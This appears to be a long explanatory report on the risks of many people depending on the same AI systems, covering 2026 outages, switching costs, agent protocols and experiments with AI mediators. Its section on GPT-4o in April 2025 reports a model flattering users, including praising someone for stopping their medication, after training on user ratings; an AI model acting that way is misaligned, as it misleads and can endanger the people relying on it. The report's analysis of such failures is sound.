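Nobody has published the number of people affected, but *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) gives counts of user reports on the website Downdetector. Around 15:00 UTC, the site had more than 35,000 reports from the United States about ChatGPT, 1,400 about Claude and 1,200 about Grok. ChatGPT had the shortest main outage but 25 times as many reports as Claude, so the counts mostly reflect how many people use each service.

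No common cause has been confirmed, but there is a fairly good circumstantial case that Claude and Grok failed for the same reason. They went down within seven minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its computers. Anthropic is one of those companies. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. But CircleID reports that Anthropic blamed its infrastructure without naming any outside provider.

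Constantin reports that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres. Grok may therefore run mostly on different machines, which counts against a simple link. If so, a single fault would have had to reach two sets of machines, as a power or network failure could.

The evidence that ChatGPT's failure had the same cause is much weaker. The ChatGPT outage began 80 minutes later, and OpenAI gave an explanation that doesn't involve Memphis. According to CircleID, Microsoft's cloud, Amazon's cloud and the network company Cloudflare reported no major incidents at the time, although a shared supplier further down the supply chain might not have a public status page. Some people also had trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage.

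The overlap could be partly chance. If each service had a three-hour outage twice a month, at random times, any given pair would overlap about once in two and a half years, but all three would overlap only about once in two hundred years. If Claude and Grok failed from a shared cause, the morning would be much less of a coincidence, because only ChatGPT's failure would need a separate explanation. Real outages also tend to cluster in working hours, when engineers change their systems and the most people are online, so overlaps happen more often than this calculation suggests.

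As CircleID points out, customers who planned to switch to another provider in an emergency had the same problem whatever the cause. Those who could use a different model from the same company may have done better. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, lists the affected models as Mythos, Fable and several versions of Opus, the company's largest. Anthropic called the list exhaustive, and it did not include the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. By 15:25 UTC, all the affected models except two versions of Opus had recovered.

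### A model that flattered everyone, 2025

A shared AI system can also fail while it appears to work normally. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered its users. People posted examples in which it praised absurd business plans and congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication.

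OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes reward an answer because it agrees with them, and adding these ratings weakened other training signals that had limited flattery. Some of OpenAI's testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because it had done well in automated tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests that could have stopped the release measured flattery.

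The update reached all users by 25 April. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours, so users had the flattering model for four or five days.

Sharing a model made this failure bigger but easier to fix. Hundreds of millions of people had the same flattering model in the same week. They could compare conversations and see that the problem was the model rather than their prompts, and OpenAI could then correct it for everyone at once. If 500 million people had each had a slightly different flattering model, they might have taken far longer to notice a pattern.

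The quick correction also depended on the flattery being obvious. A slight tendency to advise people to leave their jobs would have been harder to notice, because it would not have produced funny screenshots. Nobody knows how many people acted on GPT-4o's advice during those days, because, unlike an outage, bad advice doesn't produce error messages that can be counted.

### Two models withdrawn by order, 2026

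A shared system can also fail because someone deliberately shuts it down. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models were available again on 1 July.

They were unavailable for 19 days, compared with about three hours for Claude in September. Engineers usually want to end an outage quickly, whereas an order lasts until officials change their minds. Spare machines don't help, since an order applies to a model wherever it runs. The damage was limited because the order covered only two models, so customers could still use a less capable one.

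An order like this is not necessarily a failure. Being able to stop a dangerous model everywhere in one day is an advantage of having a single provider, and nobody can do that with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But anyone who depends on a shared system also depends on whoever can switch it off, even if the system itself never breaks.

### Funds that sold together, 2007

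The outages and the corn blight affected people who shared a product, but investors can get into similar trouble just by following similar rules. In August 2007, a number of investment funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within a few days. They had built their programs separately, but many had learned from the same historical data and published research, so they owned much the same shares and were betting against much the same others.

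The funds kept their trades secret, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which buys shares that have recently done badly and bets against those that have done well. It lost 6.85% in the three days from 7 to 9 August. Funds that traded with borrowed money would have lost several times as much. Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds had to raise cash and sold quickly, which pushed down the prices of shares the other funds owned, and that the resulting losses forced some of those funds to sell too.

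On 10 August the simulated strategy gained 5.92%, recovering most of its losses. Each fund had sold to protect itself, but their combined selling was the only reason the shares had fallen, and prices rose again when it stopped. Funds that had held on got much of their money back, but those that had sold on the third day did not.

The explanation fits the prices well, but it is inferred from a simulated strategy. It is still useful alongside the trading experiments on LLMs because it concerns real funds, which had competing owners and good reason to differ from one another. None of them could see how many others had made the same bets.

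### Rent software that worked too well

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Nothing broke in this case, and landlords who used the software may well have gained from it. The complaint was that they did so at their tenants' expense.

Suppose two landlords in one town each have 100 flats. If both ask $1,000 a month, each fills 96. If both ask $1,100, some people leave town or share a flat, and each landlord fills 92. If only one asks $1,100, that landlord fills 85 and the other fills all 100. The table shows what a landlord earns each month.

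| | Other landlord asks $1,000 | Other landlord asks $1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask $1,000** | $96,000 | $100,000 |
| **Ask $1,100** | $93,500 | $101,200 |

Like the firms with their date formats, the landlords have two stable outcomes, and both prefer the one with the higher rent. But a landlord who raises the rent alone loses $2,500 a month. If both know that they use the same software and it recommends $1,100 to each, they can raise rents together without speaking. The remaining tenants each pay $100 more, and eight previously occupied flats are empty. So a mediator can be very good for the people it coordinates while being bad for everyone else.

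The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. They alleged that landlords gave the company private lease data, which its software used to recommend rents to competing landlords, and that RealPage had about 80% of the market for such software. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

Estimates of the harm vary. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024) found signs of coordination and put the rent increase at about $25 a month per flat. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 a month, or $3.8 billion across the country in 2023. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that buildings with pricing software responded faster to the market, cutting rents and filling more flats in a downturn, so some of the software's effect was ordinary good management.

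ProPublica drew attention to the software in October 2022, but the Justice Department did not announce a proposed settlement with RealPage until November 2025. The settlement bars the company from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and allows it to train its models only on private data that is at least a year old. A monitor checks that it complies. RealPage paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing. More than two dozen landlords and managers separately agreed to pay tenants a total of over $141 million.

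The settlement lets landlords keep using the software as long as it doesn't share their competitors' private data. That remedy would do little about a general chatbot that recommended a rent of $1,100 to every landlord in a town, because it wouldn't need private data to do so.

Research on petrol stations suggests that such effects aren't limited to one company or to housing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad and colleagues, 2024) studied German stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The stations didn't announce that they were using it, so the study inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly prices moved.

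### Failures that sharing prevents

A list of shared failures doesn't show whether sharing does more harm than good, because it leaves out the failures that sharing prevented. When CrowdStrike learns of an attack on one customer and blocks it for all the others, the others have no failure to report. There is also no list of the companies that would have lost a week's work to a virus if they had used a worse security program.

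Separate failures also attract less attention than simultaneous ones. Suppose a thousand firms run their own servers, and each firm's server is down for 20 hours a year. The total is 20,000 hours, but the outages are spread over a thousand places and hundreds of days, so newspapers don't cover them. If the firms move to a shared service that fails once a year for five hours, they lose only 5,000 hours in total, but the outage makes headlines because it hits them all on the same afternoon. Anyone judging by news coverage would think the move was a mistake, even though it reduced downtime.

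They might have, though, even with fewer hours lost. If a thousand hospitals are down on different days, each can send its patients to another, which is impossible if all of them are down on the same afternoon. Comparing the two arrangements therefore requires knowing how the harm grows with the number of users who fail together, as well as how often they fail.

The list is also incomplete, and it makes shared systems look safer than they are because it consists mostly of failures that were hard to miss, such as dying plants and blank screens. GPT-4o's flattery became public because it was so crude. A shared model that made ten hospitals reject the same well-qualified nurse would cause no outage, and none of the hospitals would know that the others had rejected the nurse too.

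Better evidence would come from comparing people who shared a system with similar people who didn't, over good years as well as bad ones. The corn blight comes closest, because some farmers had planted ordinary corn in 1970, which the new strain damaged much less. But that comparison covers only the bad year, so it leaves out the money that the Texas trait had saved seed companies in the years before.

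### What supervisors and insurers conclude

Financial supervisors worry about shared AI systems because banks and funds are closely connected, so a problem at one can quickly reach others. The most detailed assessment is *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the European Union body that monitors risks to the whole financial system.

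In 2024, 13% of the EU's non-financial companies reported using some form of AI, up from 8% a year earlier. The share was above 25% in Denmark and Sweden but below 4% in Greece, Hungary, Poland, Bulgaria and Romania. The main developers of AI are not financial firms, so financial supervisors have no authority over them. Cecchetti and colleagues say that current rules mostly protect individuals and shield companies from legal liability, which may leave risks to the whole system uncovered.

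The rest is a set of warnings about what AI could do. Cecchetti and colleagues start from five familiar sources of financial crises:

- **Liquidity mismatches.** Firms owe money that people can demand sooner than the firms can raise it.
- **Common exposures.** Many firms can lose money on the same thing.
- **Interconnectedness.** One firm's losses spread to others.
- **Lack of substitutes.** Nobody else can quickly do what a failed firm did.
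- **Leverage.** Firms invest borrowed money, which multiplies their losses.

Cecchetti and colleagues then rank the features of AI that could make these worse. The first is that AI systems are hard for both supervisors and users to monitor. The second is concentration, since a small number of providers can become single points of failure. The third is the similarity of models, which can lead firms to take the same risks and react to news in the same way. The fourth is excessive trust, which they expect to build up in good times, when AI performs well and people stop checking it.

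Putting monitoring first makes sense, given that GPT-4o's fault got past OpenAI's own tests. But the ranking is based on the committee's judgment rather than measurement, and no financial crisis has yet tested it. Cecchetti and colleagues say that the uses of AI that get the most attention may not be the most likely to cause trouble. They used Google's NotebookLM to draft the executive summary, which warns about excessive trust, and then edited the draft heavily.

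The European Central Bank published a newer assessment on 18 November 2026, based on surveys and on evidence from banks and investment funds. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* summarises it. Roughly one EU enterprise in five used AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year. Banks and asset managers increasingly use it for credit scoring, fraud detection and managing investments. People are also delegating more work to AI. On Claude's website, the share of task-related conversations in which the model did the task, instead of helping a person do it, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August.

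The paper warns that reliance on a few providers could amplify risks across the financial system, even if institutions use AI for different tasks. A bank that uses AI to check for fraud and a fund that uses it to pick shares may both need the same model or cloud service at the same time. A bank can also be exposed if AI disrupts the businesses it lends to. The surveys behind these observations use different definitions and questions, so their results can't be compared directly. The paper calls for better data on who uses AI and how.

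Insurers also have reason to care whether failures are independent. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year because of a fault in its AI system. The insurer should expect to pay $10 million. If the faults are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million, and it can safely hold enough money to cover that. If all the firms depend on one model and fail together, the expected bill is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. An insurer that sets its prices by looking at one firm at a time would miss this difference, and a shared failure could bankrupt it.

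University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) presents a report that the university published with Zurich Insurance Group on 23 November. The report finds that AI systems that seem independent can share underlying weaknesses, which fits the experiments on models' errors. It warns that failures could therefore spread across many businesses and whole industries. Insurers have already seen one failure spread across many businesses in the CrowdStrike outage, when Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the large companies' losses.

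## How hard it is to switch AI systems today

Customers can move to a competitor if their AI provider fails, raises its prices or makes its model worse, provided that moving isn't too difficult or expensive. In late 2026, many people and firms switch providers or use several systems at once, so the market for AI models doesn't look locked in. Leaving is harder when an AI agent works inside an organisation's files and deals with other organisations' agents, and that kind of use is only beginning.

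### How market shares have moved

In Arthur's model, a technology with a big enough lead wins every new user. ChatGPT seemed to have such a lead at the end of 2024, with 87.2% of web traffic to AI chatbots, but its share later fell to 68%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) compares visits to seven chatbots' websites, using Similarweb's traffic estimates.

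| Share of web visits | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Apr 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | 76.5% | 73.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| **Gemini** | 5.6% | 14.0% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| **Claude** | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| **Four others** | 16.6% | 10.5% | 9.7% | 6.9% |

Visits to ChatGPT fell only slightly, from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion a year later, but its share shrank because visits to Gemini more than doubled and visits to Claude rose more than sixfold. The market's growth went to ChatGPT's competitors, which is the opposite of what Arthur's model predicts for a locked-in market. The figures are weaker evidence that people who relied on ChatGPT have left it.

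Web visits also leave out app use. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to data from the research firm Apptopia, ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later. Grok had 15.2% in the same data, several times its share of web visits. The two measures differ on which systems gained, but on both, ChatGPT lost about a third or more of its share in little over a year.

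The market is still concentrated. ChatGPT and Gemini together have 81% of the web visits in Momentic's comparison, and Google, which owns Gemini, also runs the email and search services that many Gemini users depend on. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June and found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. But the shares depend heavily on the task, and for coding, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 39% and Claude for 33%.

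Surveys of firms are harder to trust because investors in AI companies ran several of them. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, found that OpenAI's share of the business market had fallen from 50% to 34% by late 2024 (Willison, 2024). By mid-2025, Menlo found Anthropic ahead, with 32% to OpenAI's 25% (TechBriefly, 2025). Another venture capital firm, a16z, found that OpenAI still received about 56% of large companies' spending on models at the end of 2025, but a16z is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder points out.

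A survey of about 500 firms by Enterprise Technology Research avoids this problem. SaaStr reports that in March 2026, 56% of them used OpenAI's models and planned to continue. The figures were 48% for Claude and 40% for Gemini, up from 21% and 27% a year earlier. The three shares for 2026 add up to 144%, so at least 22% of the firms must use two or more of the three. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by August, spending data from the corporate card company Ramp showed OpenAI regaining ground on Anthropic. Such quick reversals suggest that firms are not locked in to one provider.

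### Whether customers stay

The best evidence on individual customers comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which used records of 114 billion card transactions by American consumers, up to April 2026. About 2.9% of consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Of the people paying a given provider, only 20% to 45% were still paying it a year later, and switching rose when a company released a major new model. Consumers differed a lot in how much they valued AI, but had much weaker preferences between providers.

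Data from the bank PNC are compatible with this, although CBS News cites the bank's finding that AI subscriptions are "getting stickier" and last seven months on average. If customers leave at a steady rate, that average means only about 16% remain after a year. PNC's average may include people who are still subscribing, in which case the true average is longer. Either way, customers in both sets of data leave fairly easily.

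Someone who stops paying for ChatGPT may have gone back to the free version or given up on AI rather than moved to Claude. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the card records also leave out free users and firms' contracts. Those two groups include most of the people and institutions in question. One of the paper's four authors is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the company that supplied the data.

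Many people don't have to switch because they already use several assistants. In Zou's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users, only 17.6% used a single one. The rest had at least tried a second, but only about 43% of all users had different main assistants for different kinds of task. The 43% figure is the better guide to how many people could cope if their usual assistant disappeared.

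Egan and colleagues find that paying for several services has become less common as each service has come to do more. If ChatGPT and Claude can do the same things, a subscriber to one has little reason to pay for the other. This similarity makes it easy to leave a provider, but it also makes people less likely to have a backup when theirs fails.

### What a customer leaves behind

**History and preferences.** After two years of use, an assistant may remember a user's allergies, their children's names and the tone they prefer in letters. ChatGPT users can download their conversations as a file. In October 2025, Anthropic added a way to bring memories to Claude, in which the user asks the old assistant to write out what it remembers and pastes that into Claude. This transfers the main facts in a few minutes, but loses anything the old assistant leaves out.

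Researchers have developed better methods. *MIGRO* (2026) presents a memory system that is separate from any one model. In one test, its developers built a memory with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, then moved it to a model from the French company Mistral and on to one from Google. Every model answered questions better with the transferred memory than with only the recent conversation or no memory. This is a form of converter, but it works only if the company you are leaving lets you take the memory.

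Moving a long history also costs money, because the new provider has to process it from the beginning. The old provider has usually kept a processed copy, called a cache, and charges much less to reuse it. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026), sending a history of 200,000 tokens to a new provider cost about 26 times as much as reusing the old provider's cache. But the new provider was 44% cheaper than the old one would have been without the cache, so the paper treats the extra charge as the value of the cache and finds no separate penalty for switching.

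The customer still loses that value, but only once per history, because the new provider then makes its own cache. Momentic gives a price of $0.10 per million tokens for Anthropic's cheapest recent model, so processing a 200,000-token history costs two cents. A company with a million such histories would pay only $20,000.

**Instructions and workflows.** Firms write long instructions and test them until one model behaves as they want, and another model may respond differently to the same instructions. An AI agent can now do much of the rewriting, but testing the result is harder. A hospital that changes the model in its triage assistant has to check that the new one doesn't send the wrong patients home. Firms have to repeat these tests even if they never change provider, though, because providers retire old models within a few years. A firm with a good set of tests can use them on another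 provider's model too.

**Connections to data** are probably the strongest source of lock-in for organisations. An agent that answers staff questions may need access to email, contracts and personnel files, with rules about who may see what. Switching providers means another security review and new permissions for each source. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a provider may store a firm's documents in its own searchable database, which is costly to export, so switching can become harder even as prices fall. Consumers face a milder form of this lock-in. Google began connecting Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search in early 2026 (Lisa, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, 2026), and no other assistant can copy that without Google's cooperation.

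Most of what staff learn on one AI assistant still works on the next, because people give instructions to all of them in ordinary language. Typists, by contrast, couldn't take their QWERTY speed to another keyboard layout. But staff who switch assistants can no longer rely on their sense of where the old model tends to go wrong, which takes time to acquire and matters most in risky work.

**Contracts.** Firms can often get a discount by paying for tokens in advance, which gives them a reason not to switch until they have used those tokens. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has taken a hard line on discounts once customers use up their tokens, which has given OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms.

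**Gains from user data.** If each new user greatly improved a model, the leader would keep pulling ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies with closed models may gain an advantage by training directly on users' feedback. So far, user data hasn't kept competitors away. Claude had 1.4% of web visits in early 2025, yet Egan and colleagues find that the leading models' abilities have converged. They also note that AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data, which excludes much of the most valuable material. Feedback can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings.

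Some people are attached to the way a particular model talks, which they can't keep by exporting their data. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for subscribers within days.

There are few public accounts of a firm spending heavily to change models. This is weak evidence that switching is cheap, because firms rarely publish their failed projects, and those that decided not to try have nothing to publish. The best-known moves are by companies with unusual resources. Microsoft was reportedly replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own to save money (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*), but a regional hospital has no models of its own to use instead. After the US government's order in June made two of Anthropic's models unavailable, *AI vendor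 dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion piece in TechRadar, urged firms to plan how they would keep operating if their access changed overnight. Its author works for a company that sells support services, but the advice is sound.

### Prices and open-weight models

Momentic reports that list prices were still falling in October. This is only limited evidence against lock-in, because although a provider could charge captive customers more, one that expects to lock customers in has good reason to sell cheaply at first. Firms' total bills have still risen as they use AI for more work. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) describes some firms switching suppliers in response, which is stronger evidence against lock-in.

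Open-weight models limit what any provider can later do to its customers. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that these models can hold down prices without a large market share, because a customer only needs to be able to use one. How much they protect customers depends on how good the models are.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in days, by finding the first proprietary model that matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it will grow daily until someone releases a better open-weight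 model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Three months is probably at the optimistic end of the estimates. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. In April the US government's testing centre judged that the Chinese company DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

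For most purposes, even an eight-month lag is a small loss compared with having no model at all. A firm that was happy with last spring's best model can now do the same work with an open-weight model, which no provider can withdraw. It will probably still need to rent computers, because the leading open-weight models are too large for ordinary office machines, but it can choose who to rent them from.

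A customer can replace ChatGPT with Claude in an afternoon and still depend on the same few companies for computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had over 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in late 2025, and Nvidia has sold most of the chips that run large models. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, but programmers have spent nearly twenty years writing software for Nvidia's, which makes other chips harder to adopt.

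### Protocols that connect agents

A firm that wants four AI models to work with 25 tools might have to build 100 connections, one for each pair. If every model and tool follows one standard, the firm needs only 29, one for each model and tool, and can add a fifth model with one more. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is one such standard.

To use it, a firm puts a small program called a server in front of a tool, such as its customer database. When an AI application connects, the server sends a list of its functions with a description of each. The model reads the list and might request a customer's last order. The application passes this request to the server, which looks up the order and returns it. These steps are the same whichever model the application uses.

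Agent2Agent, which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents from different companies work together without revealing how they work inside. Each agent publishes a "card", a file that lists its skills and how to reach it. A retailer's agent can read the card of a courier's agent, request a delivery and receive updates until the job is finished.

Neither protocol still belongs to the company that invented it. Google gave Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects, in June 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anyone can use either protocol for free, and no single company can withdraw it. However, employees of large technology companies make many of the technical decisions, so the firms and users who depend on the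 protocols have less say over how they change.

These protocols make models easier to replace, but *Token Economics for LLM Agents* points out that each application still has its own ways of choosing models, signing users in and presenting results. Customers can therefore find it hard to leave a company even if it supports the open standard.

Firms may also become locked into the protocol itself. Suppose a firm has connected 25 tools and 40 suppliers through one protocol, and somebody invents a better one. The firm gains nothing from the new protocol until the toolmakers and suppliers support it, just as a Swedish driver couldn't switch to driving on the right before other drivers did. A serious security flaw in the old protocol would affect the firm, the toolmakers and the suppliers, whichever models they used.

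This kind of lock-in should do less harm than dependence on one company's model. No owner can exploit it by raising the price, and a protocol doesn't give anyone advice. Firms can also change over gradually, because software can support two protocols at once, like the Swedish buses with doors on both sides.

### A firm decides whether to switch

Suppose a medical supplies distributor uses an AI agent that places orders with the agents of ten partners. A better model, which the distributor expects to use for two years, would save it $120,000 a year. Switching would cost a one-time $150,000 for new connections, tests and staff time. The new system can't deal directly with the old one, so each partner that stays on the old system would cost the distributor another $12,000 a year because people would have to handle its orders by hand.

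net gain = 2 × ($120,000 − $12,000 × partners that stay) − $150,000

| Partners that also move | Yearly gain after lost compatibility | Net gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | $0 | −$150,000 |
| **Five** | $60,000 | −$30,000 |
| **Seven** | $84,000 | $18,000 |
| **All ten** | $120,000 | $90,000 |

The distributor should move if it expects at least seven partners to move at the same time. If they all follow a year later, it still loses $30,000, because it gains nothing in the first year. If the partners have similar costs and gains, they may all stay with a system they would all like to leave.

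If migration cost $30,000 instead of $150,000, the distributor would still lose $30,000 by moving alone, because the lost compatibility cancels the whole yearly saving. A common protocol that preserved 90% of the compatibility would help much more. Each partner that stayed on the old system would then cost the distributor only $1,200 a year, so even if migration cost $150,000 and no partner moved, the distributor would gain $66,000 over two years.

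The value of switching also depends on how long the better model stays better. Suppose compatibility is perfect, but the distributor's current provider catches up after 64 days, the time between the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Having the better model for those 64 days is worth only about $21,000, so paying $150,000 to move would be a mistake. A firm may therefore stay with its provider because it expects the provider to catch up before the move would pay for itself, not because it is locked in.

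## Experiments on how AI advisers and mediators affect groups of people

People may stay with a shared AI system even if it is easy to leave, because it helps them agree with one another. Researchers have tested AI mediators on thousands of people. Other experiments have measured whether advice from a common source makes people's ideas and opinions more alike.

### Deals that a trusted go-between could open

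Suppose a clinic would pay up to $60,000 for a used scanner, and a hospital would sell it for anything above $50,000. Both would gain from a sale at $55,000. But neither wants to reveal its limit, so the clinic offers $45,000, the hospital asks for $65,000, and each decides the other isn't serious. If both told their limits to a go-between they trusted to keep them secret, it could tell them a deal is possible and suggest a price.

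Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes six coordination tools in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. The easiest to build is probably fast facilitation, in which an AI system would privately interview between 3 and 300 people, work out where they agree and disagree, and revise a proposal until most of them could accept it. In automated negotiation, another of the tools, each party's AI delegate would negotiate with the others through a neutral mediator, which could use confidential information without passing it on.

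The third tool is cheap arbitration. Suppose a contract would earn two small firms $2,000 in total, but there is a 5% chance of a dispute that would cost $50,000 to settle. The expected cost is $2,500, so they don't sign. If an AI arbitrator could settle the dispute for $500, the expected cost would fall to $25. Cheap arbitration would therefore help even firms that never have a dispute, by making more contracts worth signing. In Forethought's version, the arbitrator gathers documents, interviews both sides and explains its decision, and either side can pay to appeal to human auditors or the courts.

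The other tools would introduce people who could gain from working together, check institutions' public claims against their internal records, and confirm, without exposing a party's secrets, that it is keeping to a deal. Forethought suggests that better checks might have prevented the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

Even a perfectly trustworthy mediator can't arrange every worthwhile deal, because people have reasons to mislead it. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983. Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an item at some amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. A sale is worthwhile when the buyer values the item more, which happens half the time. But if both can lie about their values, the best any mediator can do without a subsidy is arrange a sale when the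 buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's. This achieves 84% of the possible gain but misses 44% of the worthwhile deals. Forethought accepts that people will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator, and hopes that good design can make this rare.

Tools that help people coordinate can also hurt people outside the group, as the landlords' rent software did. Forethought warns that companies could use such tools to fix prices, or a small group to plan a coup. It expects the benefits of some versions to outweigh these dangers, but most of these tools don't exist yet.

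### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an early form of fast facilitation on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people will agree if they debate under ideal conditions.

People discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually in groups of five. Each person privately wrote their opinion in a short paragraph. One LLM drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the winning statements. The participants then ranked these and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system wrote new statements that took the criticisms into account.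 Each question took about 15 minutes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

In one experiment, 75 groups had a human mediator as well as the AI. The human mediator was a randomly chosen participant who received training and could earn a bonus for writing popular statements. People preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better than the AI. But the AI took only seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

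The discussions also brought people's own opinions closer together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. However, opinions converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the mediator's skill may matter more than whether it is an AI.

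The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, produced agreement without ignoring the minority. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their views received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

A representative sample of 200 people from the UK took part in three weekly sessions. On five of nine questions, opinions in separate groups tended to shift in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

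Separate groups may have moved the same way because they found the same good arguments, or because the same AI pushed them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues checked whether groups shifted more when the AI's statements leaned to one side of the members' opinions, and found no significant link. This is evidence against a push from the AI but doesn't rule it out, because a statement can take a balanced position and still give one side the better arguments.

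### What later tests found

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, found less benefit when groups talked live and decided about real money. They had 879 people, in groups of three, divide a $7,200 donation budget among charities in five-minute discussions. In the larger of two experiments, groups talked once without a facilitator and once with each of two AI facilitators. One mostly summarised, and the other asked questions when a discussion seemed to be going wrong.

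Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because the typical group's agreement score was already about 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. Most people still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it made sure everyone was heard, though people's shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. The summarising facilitator wrote more words than the three people combined.

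The facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one, than on their own. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AI made members' unusual proposals seem more acceptable by repeating them. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, a mediator can shift a group's decision without members noticing, even when they are happy with the mediator and agree no more than before.

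AI mediation looks more promising in angry disputes. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play a seller whose customer wants a refund for a basketball jersey. The seller and customer have also posted bad reviews of each other. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

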